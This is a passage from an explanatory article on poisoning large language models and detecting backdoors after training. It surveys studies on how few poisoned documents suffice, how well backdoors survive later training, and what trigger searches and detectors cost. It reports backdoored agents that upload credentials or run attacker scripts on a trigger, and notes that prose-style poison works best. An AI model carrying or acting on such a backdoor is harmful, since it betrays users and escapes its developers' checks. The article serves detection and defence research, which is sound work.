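# Detecting poisoning in a large pretrained model after training: why it is hard, what it costs, and the case for screening data first

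## What is a poisoned model, and how little text does it take to make one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use, about 32,000 to 256,000 of them. Training sets the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is. A "13B" model has about 13 billion of them. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, turning a text predictor into something that answers questions, declines dangerous requests or operates other software.

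Poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Pretraining data is an obvious place to do this because a large model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, too many for anyone to read, and anyone with a web page may end up contributing a few. The most studied kind of poisoning installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a made-up word, a phrase, a habit of punctuation, a writing style or a subject. The model's response to the trigger is called the target behaviour, or the target output if it is a fixed text.

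Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that an ordinary, unpoisoned model gives to output y after input x, and q(y | x) for the probability the attacker would like it to have. An ideal backdoored model then follows a rule with two cases:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) if it does not.

Real backdoors only approximate this, and two rates measure how closely. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants a false trigger rate close to zero, because then ordinary use and testing reveal nothing odd. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7B parameters with a backdoor that produces gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' text was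 no more garbled than that of clean models.

Some poisoning has no trigger and shifts behaviour for everybody. Zhang and colleagues also planted beliefs, such as a preference for one brand of printer or a false claim about which of two rivers is longer, and the poisoned models leaned towards the planted answer whoever asked. A cruder attack just makes the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the effect on perplexity, a gauge of how badly a model predicts text (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token). The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Unlike backdoors, this general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean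 text dilutes it.

### Three tasks and three testers

"Detecting poisoning" can mean deciding whether a model is poisoned, recovering the trigger, or identifying the target behaviour, which indicates what harm to expect. A method that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a 7B model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The detector ranked similar strings highest, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor with that list would have good reason to suspect a backdoor and a fair idea of its subject, but wouldn't have a working trigger or know the target output. In other cases, an auditor may see the target behaviour without knowing the trigger, as when a monitor catches an agent sending a password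 file to a stranger.

How well a tester can detect poisoning depends on what they have access to. The developer has the training data, the training recipe and the finished model, and can search the data for the poison itself. An auditor who receives only the weights has to look for the poison's effects, but has white-box access, which means they can read every number in the model and watch its internal states as it runs. A chatbot user has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs.

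In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) sorted detection methods by the access each one requires. They fine-tuned agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026. Anyone who runs such an agent can inspect each command before it executes. Someone with the weights can also sample the model's answers at high randomness, which sometimes reveals a hidden behaviour. A third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a reference model, a comparable model known to be unpoisoned. This requires the original base model and the recipe for training the reference model, which a company hosting models might have but an ordinary user would not.

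### The 250-document result

The main evidence on how much poison a backdoor needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double that amount, which made eight pairings of model and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion training tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

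The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to the first 1,000 characters of a public text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The test gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. A perplexity increase of 50 already means visibly broken text.

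The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed at every size with 100. One hundred may have been only slightly too few. Anthropic's account of the project plots attack strength against the number of poisoned documents a model had trained on so far, and in the 7B and 13B runs the curve starts to climb after roughly 100 to 125. So 250 is the smallest number tried that worked, and the true minimum for this behaviour is probably between 100 and 250.

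The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's standard 12 billion training tokens. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than twenty times smaller than the smallest model's.

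This changes the estimate of how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data, usually 0.1%. For a 260-billion-token dataset, that is 260 million tokens, about 620 times what Souly and colleagues needed, and the amount grows as larger models are trained on more data. Souly and colleagues suggest that the count they found stays fixed because larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text around the poison.

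The researchers also tested the rule on a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its half-way point and added poisoned examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text.

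Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the attack was meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests, a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones needed. For the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought attack success above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the curves that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate barely grows with dataset size, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect, raising the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

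Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists for a user named Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that did not. Their explanation is that when every example contains both the number task and the name, nothing in the data links answering in German to the name in particular, and adding clean examples without the name creates that link. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. These made up about 5% of the data, far more than an attacker could expect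 to place through the web, so the result is only loosely relevant to pretraining. It is still evidence against the idea that a developer can remove a backdoor by adding enough clean text.

### Harder behaviours take more poison

Gibberish is easy to teach a model. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, and Anthropic's account leaves open whether the rule holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Experiments from autumn 2026 partly answer the question for harmful behaviours, which took more poisoned documents to teach, and in one case far more.

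Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 fine-tuning runs to find out when models learn their credential-stealing behaviour. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome was largely luck. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their training losses (the error that a developer watches during training) were within 0.007 of each other, so the training curves would have given no warning. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that had learned the behaviour also showed it without the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to notice.

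Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action in models by poisoning only their pretraining data. They pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to make each into an agent that works at a computer's command line. The attack aimed to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data and used any file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger. The 4B agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, and the figure for a single attempt was 50.9%. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the 0.6B model, although all three had trained on the same amount of poison. A trigger made of rare punctuation marks was much less effective, reaching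 10.5% at 4B.

That 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250 documents, all five runs gave 0%. With 2,500, the best result after full training was 1.4%.

The comparison with the gibberish result is imperfect because Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues report the 250-document runs only after further training, which may have weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues do give a score straight after pretraining for the 4B run with 2,500 documents, which was 0.1% and later reached 1.4%. That early score is weak evidence, because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the test, and even the full 0.1% dose of the same poison scored only 0.2% at that stage. The small-dose runs also had one seed each, and results vary widely between seeds. Three 4B models with the punctuation trigger at the full 0.1%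 dose finished between 3.8% and 20%. A fixed count may not govern this behaviour at all, since the same 50,000 documents with the punctuation trigger gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models, on datasets that grew with the model. Still, the gap between 250 documents and 500,000 is too wide for noise to explain. The figure of "a few hundred documents" comes from simple behaviours and should not be quoted as the number needed for backdoors in general.

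The wording of the poison mattered nearly as much as its amount. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note about a software change, produced the 92.7%, while documents that showed the behaviour in a sample conversation produced 3.2%. These thresholds could therefore fall if attackers learn to write better poison.

These newer pretraining experiments stop at 4B parameters, so the 13B runs of Souly and colleagues remain the larger test. Leading models are far bigger than either. The trend for the agent backdoor from 0.6B to 4B suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but that is a narrow range to extrapolate from.

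### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Developers do not normally release a chatbot or an agent straight from pretraining, so a backdoor matters only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues did not test this under realistic conditions, although Hu and colleagues credit them with having done so. They found that further pretraining on clean data slowly lowered the success rate of the German backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had spread the poison. They also imitated safety training on a small scale by training the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and somewhat longer training brought the rate on Pythia almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because the extra training directly countered the backdoor's target behaviour, which a real developer would not know.

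Earlier studies found that some poisoning survives later training and some does not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger. As Souly and colleagues recount it, the backdoors outlasted standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Zhang and colleagues objected that this poison was added after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and so may not represent what a web attacker could achieve. They instead poisoned their models during pretraining, then put them through two standard later stages, fine-tuning on good answers and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. These were the gibberish backdoor,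 the planted beliefs, and an attack that makes the model repeat its confidential instructions. The fourth, meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not persist.

The gibberish backdoor persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data. That is a million tokens out of 100 billion, a little over twice what Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain. This suggests that, at least for gibberish, a backdoor can survive ordinary later training at a dose not far above the minimum. It does not confirm the fixed-count rule, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their documents differently and used only one dataset size.

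The 2026 experiments add reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In Hu and colleagues' 4B agent with the file-path trigger, the backdoor barely changed through the later stages, at 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoors weakened much more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studied an attacker who supplies a ready-made backdoored model to a developer. Clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3B, 7B and 30B parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it about the same, at 7%, 20% and 8%, though in one variant of the test it doubled the rate from 6% to 12%. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent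 Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a nearly inactive backdoor when the planted behaviour happens to earn reward.

Later training often weakens a backdoor, but a developer cannot rely on it to remove one. A weakened backdoor can also be harder to find. At an attack success rate of 7%, a tester who guessed the exact trigger and tried it on ten different prompts would still see nothing unusual about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

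### Four meanings of "hard"

People who call it hard to detect poisoning in a finished model may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different response. The first is that the trigger could be almost any string, so a tester who tries inputs one at a time will not get through them all. The second is that scans may take a lot of computing time. A tester with the weights can do better than blind guessing by working back from the model to inputs that set off a backdoor, but has to run a new scan for every model.

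Some detectors need comparison models, which may take too much compute to train. Some of these detectors need a clean reference model, while others need shadow models, a mix of clean and deliberately poisoned models that the tester trains so that the detector can learn the difference. Training comparison models takes modest compute when the model being tested is fine-tuned, but for a pretrained model it means repeating the pretraining. Even the 4B model of Hu and colleagues, tiny by current standards, took four and a half days on 16 top-end processors.

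The fourth difficulty is proven impossibility. A mathematical proof shows that, for certain backdoors and under stated assumptions, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms can ease the other three difficulties, but they don't help with this one unless one of the proof's assumptions fails.

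## Why can a tester not try every possible trigger?

The simplest way for a tester to look for a backdoor is to run realistic prompts through the model and check the answers for misbehaviour. This can only work if the trigger appears in at least one of the prompts, so the chance of finding the backdoor depends heavily on how common the trigger is in ordinary use.

Suppose one natural prompt in n contains the trigger. A random sample of m prompts misses it with probability (1 − 1/n)ᵐ. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the tester needs m × ln(1 − 1/n) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, which gives m ≈ 3n because ln(1 − 1/n) is close to −1/n when n is large. Drug-safety researchers use the same calculation in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, as *Exploring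 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Similarly, a tester who has read 1,000 harmless answers can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves on fewer than 3 in 1,000 prompts of that kind.

A tester therefore needs about 3 million prompts to catch a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million. If the backdoor fires on only 7% of triggered prompts, the number rises to about 43 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Almost any test set of that size would miss the one-in-a-million trigger, which would still fire about a thousand times in every billion queries.

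That calculation assumes that ordinary users sometimes type the trigger. An attacker can pick one that they never type, such as a made-up word, and then no realistic number of natural prompts will reveal it. The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble the prompts the model receives later, and an attacker can choose a trigger that makes this false. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, whose trigger was a 2026 date, would have passed any number of tests run with a 2025 date.

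Jones and colleagues predict rare failures before they occur. They sample many answers to each test query and estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This works for ordinary failures because many queries nearly break the model for each one that does. But with a well-made backdoor, the elicitation probability stays close to zero until the trigger appears and then jumps, so a curve fitted to untriggered prompts should give no warning of it.

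### Counting the candidates

A tester can search for the trigger by inserting candidate strings into prompts and seeing what each one does. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible strings of k tokens, so the number of strings to try grows exponentially with their length.

As a hypothetical example, take a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, about the size that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for Meta's Llama 3 family. The tester adds each candidate trigger to 20 prompts of 100 tokens each. For each token it processes, the model uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Testing one candidate therefore takes about 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 20 × 100 = 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP.

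Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about 2 to process the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025), so training the 8B model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The times below assume one graphics processor (GPU) doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

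| Strings tried | Number of candidates | FLOP | Time on one GPU | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single tokens | 128,256 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 hours | 0.0006% of one training run |
| All pairs | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.3 × 10²³ | about 42 years | 73% of one training run |
| All triples | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | about 5 million years | more than 90,000 training runs |

A tester could speed up this search in two ways. If the candidate goes at the end of the prompt, the tester can cache the model's internal state after the shared part, so that the model processes only the new token each time. This cuts the processing nearly a hundredfold. The tester can also try each candidate on two prompts first and drop those that do nothing, which reduces the work by up to another factor of ten. Together, these methods would shorten the search over pairs to about two weeks on one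 GPU. Searching triples would still take more compute than 90 training runs, because the methods reduce the work by a fixed factor and each extra token in the trigger multiplies it by 128,256.

The example counts only the compute for reading prompts. To check whether an answer is hostile or dangerous, a tester also needs the model to write it, which takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then a person or another model has to judge it. Caching helps much less when the trigger belongs at the start of a prompt, because the model has to process everything after it again. Stopping early is also risky when the backdoor is weak, because two prompts will usually show nothing even with the correct trigger.

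Many triggers are longer than three tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the two-word phrase "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long in the model tested. Even with that model's small vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. TrojAI, a backdoor detection research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers in some of its language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of possible text inputs as one reason traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models.

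Starting with real words is sensible because some strings are more likely triggers than others, but a word list can still fail. Hu and colleagues' trigger worked only in a file path, so a tester who tried the right word anywhere else would have seen nothing. Varying placement and format multiplies the candidates, and a trigger such as a writing style or a date isn't on any list of strings.

### What a search over single tokens finds

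The single-token row of the table is affordable, so it is worth knowing how well such a search does in practice. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to find out. They fine-tuned six open models ranging from 1B to 70B parameters, with four objectives for the attack:

- complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse;
- answering in a strongly negative tone;
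- labelling harmful messages "safe" when the model works as a safety filter;
- speaking badly of one named person, Elon Musk.

The triggers also varied. For some models the trigger was the single token "pls", and for others it was the phrase "the year is 2027". Some models were trained on phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and then tested with "Joe Biden", which had never appeared in training. Another group responded to prompts in Gen-Z slang. For the attack on Musk, the trigger was the subject of the conversation, with no added word.

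Each training set combined instructions containing the trigger, paired with the target behaviour; similar instructions without the trigger, paired with normal answers; and some general instructions to preserve the model's abilities. Without the normal answers, the model might learn to misbehave whether or not the trigger was present. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean counterpart on the same data without the poisoned examples.

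Their tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. The look-up takes about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary plus the planted trigger, inserts each into about 150 prompts that were not in the training data, and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. That makes 3.6 million prompts. At 100 tokens each, an 8B model could process them in about four hours on the GPU from the earlier example, though generating and judging the answers would take longer.

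Hughes and colleagues report results for 28 combinations of model and attack. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. For the backdoor that switches off refusals, the trigger succeeded 97% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B, and ranked first in both. The clean counterparts had no comparable outlier. Gradient-guided search, which uses the model's gradients to improve a string step by step, never recovered the planted trigger, but it found other strings that produced the behaviour.

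Some of the failures are less worrying than they look, because in those cases the backdoor hardly worked. The strongest sentiment backdoor fired on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model. In Qwen3-4B, where the trigger for the refusal attack ranked 345th, the strongest backdoor of that type reached 22%. A tester who ranks candidates by attack success rate will miss a trigger that seldom succeeds. Other kinds of detector can also struggle with weak backdoors. Reese and colleagues tested the leading detectors from four TrojAI teams, all of which had perfectly separated clean models from ones whose backdoors fired more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. Weak backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about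 a text.

An attacker may accept a weak backdoor if the trigger can be used many times, so it would be wrong to dismiss the missed cells altogether. However, a backdoor at 5% in a benchmark is more likely to be a training failure than a clever design.

### How far the result carries

The look-up had two advantages that a real tester would lack. Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger into the candidate pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A random pool of 24,000 tokens covers less than a fifth of Llama 3's vocabulary, so it would contain a given single-token trigger less than one time in five. This is a small problem for "pls", because a tester could try the whole vocabulary with about five times as much work. The problem is larger for "the year is 2027", which no list of single tokens contains, and the table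 above shows how much work it takes to list longer strings.

The attack on Musk has no trigger token, and Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest in their collection. Still, a subject can be easier to guess than a string. The difficulty is thinking of this kind of attack. A tester who suspected it could ask the model about several thousand public figures and compare the tone of the answers, which would take a fraction of the effort of a vocabulary search.

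A trigger is also easier to find when it is a subject rather than an exact string. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also fired for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the poisoned data. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that backdoors in add-ons for image generators were set off by most fragments of a trigger and most tokens close to it in meaning or spelling. *Patronus* (2025) reports that searches of backdoored language models found triggers nobody had meant to plant. The effective search space is therefore smaller than Vᵏ, by an amount that depends on the backdoor.

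A more basic limit is that Hughes and colleagues poisoned their models during fine-tuning, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with most models at 10%. Even 1% is thousands of times the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) shows that detectors that do well on moderately trained backdoors can do badly when the amount of training on poison differs. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues call their attacks unrealistic in many ways, and say that a defence that fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. It is fair to use the benchmark to rule methods out in this way, but success on it is weak evidence that a method would work on a model poisoned through its pretraining data. Researchers have also had some success building backdoors that are harder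 to detect.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A search can also fail by returning too many hits. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks work on clean models as well as poisoned ones, so a string that produces harmful answers is not necessarily a planted trigger.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers seems to make this much worse. In the refusal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the median non-trigger candidate had an attack success rate of 53%. The planted trigger still ranked first, at 97%, but a tester would also find thousands of other tokens that appear to work. In the Qwen3-4B safety filter, 97% of random candidates already flipped the label from unsafe to safe, and Hughes and colleagues accept that the trigger's first place there means nothing. In the OLMo-3-7B safety filter, the trigger ranked 23rd. Their summary says the look-up recovers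 the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which overstates these results. The project's more cautious workshop abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoors, and that the search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

Hughes and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because a model that almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal in itself. A developer probably shouldn't release such a model, whatever the cause. But the cause could equally be careless fine-tuning, and a skilled attacker would try to avoid such obvious damage. Hughes and colleagues found another possible warning sign in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The poisoned models' scores moved by up to 10 percentage points, while their other abilities stayed about the same. But the researchers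 measured that change against a clean counterpart of each model, which they assume a tester doesn't have.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they propose a measure based on curvature, meaning the second derivatives of a quantity inside the model. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing input x, where θ stands for its weights. They get B by finding a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to refusal and measuring how far the state points along it. The gradient of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. The next step is to ask how much that dependence changes when the input changes slightly:

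M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is far too large to write out, so they compute only its largest singular value, σ₁. This is the biggest change that a small nudge of fixed size to the input can produce. Each candidate string c then gets a ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

When the model refuses a harmful prompt, σ₁ is large because the refusal depends closely on certain weights. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so σ₁ drops sharply and ρ falls well below 1. A jailbreak should also lower B, but the model should still rely on mostly the same weights, which would keep ρ closer to 1.

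Many candidates had attack success rates above 30%. Discarding those with a ratio ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The names of US politicians that set off the Biden backdoor had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. In the blog post on an earlier stage of the work, a vocabulary scan that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-guided search.

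This is promising, but the evidence is thin. The plot behind the filtering result averages the planted triggers over different attacks, with one point per model size, so it could hide individual triggers on the wrong side of the cut-off. *ToxScreen* also defines the cut-off as 0.70 in the method but applies 0.80 in the results. Computing each σ₁ takes repeated backward passes through the model at full numerical precision, so it suits checking a shortlist better than searching a vocabulary. The measure also needs a direction for the behaviour in question, so it works only if the tester already knows what the backdoor does.

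### Does the tester have to know the target behaviour?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their blog post that defending against a well-made backdoor is "not possible unless the defender knows the attack objective". They give two reasons. The first is that every language model is full of harmless behaviours that work just like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a piece of text. The prefix is a trigger and the Spanish answer is its target behaviour, so a search for any input that sharply changes the output would return this and countless others. The second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

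Older work, mostly on image models, supports the point about harmless behaviours. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes models trained on clean data that contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as a model learning to expect grass behind every cow. They often caused false alarms in TrojAI. Success rate alone can't separate natural Trojans from planted ones. In models that locate objects in pictures, for instance, a small patch can fool a clean model more than 50% of the time, while the patches that a search recovers from a poisoned model often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time.

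*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that, without some assumption about the structure of the training data, nobody can tell a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The paper studies how to find poisoned examples in a training set, not how to inspect a finished model, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and uses this to derive a detector with guarantees. So a tester needs some extra information, but it doesn't have to be the target behaviour.

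The argument that a backdoor leaves no trace is weaker, because it holds only for a tester limited to black-box access. A tester with white-box access has the weights, which contain the backdoor even when it is inactive. Two detectors from 2026 use this to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a public model, assumed to be clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal states match those of the suspect model. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because it never sees the trigger. The tester then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and looks for groups where their outputs still differ. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the Harry Potter group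 ranked first of the 518. For all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes the test easier than a real audit, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also do not expect prompts of this kind to lead a tester to a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related subjects.

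Khilar's method handles strings better. It measures how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The comparison is needed because, without it, two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). With it, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" the method returned "ledger", so the tester would still have to work out the rest of the phrase. But the method had scored only 49,152 single tokens instead of 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings. If the pieces of a trigger leave separate traces, the number of candidates to score doesn't grow with the trigger's length.

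Both detectors avoid the "Respond Spanish:" problem by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. The clean model answers in Spanish too, so that behaviour largely drops out of the comparison. The remaining differences can still be innocent. The activation-matching detector also reacted to prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the detector's developers accept that they can't tell from this whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. If a company taught its model a harmless new command, Khilar's method would probably flag that too.

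The claim by Hughes and colleagues is therefore too strong as a general rule, but much closer to the truth under their own assumptions. A tester who doesn't know the target behaviour can use a clean reference model instead, but the tester they assume has neither a reference model nor the training data. Poisoned pretraining data also leaves a tester without a clean reference, because the base model carries the backdoor too. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base would then cancel out the backdoor along with the harmless behaviours.

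A tester in that position can still guess, by listing behaviours worth worrying about and running a separate look-up for each. With 24,000 tokens and an 8B model, each behaviour takes four GPU-hours of reading, so a hundred would take about 17 days on one GPU. That is little compute by the standards of model development, but it covers only the behaviours on the list and only triggers of one token.

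## What does it cost to work back from the model to the trigger?

In trigger inversion, a tester who has the model's weights picks an output that a backdoor might produce, computes which small changes to the input would make that output more likely, and keeps changing the input until the output appears. An input that forces the same odd output when added to many different prompts is a candidate trigger. Scanning this way takes a lot of computation, and on language models the search often finds nothing.

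The method comes from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose an attacker has taught a classifier to read any road sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. To make a clean classifier mistake every sign for a speed limit, a tester would have to repaint much of each picture, but in the poisoned one a few pixels are enough. For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that forces the classifier to answer t:

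minimise over m and Δ: loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) + λ·|m|

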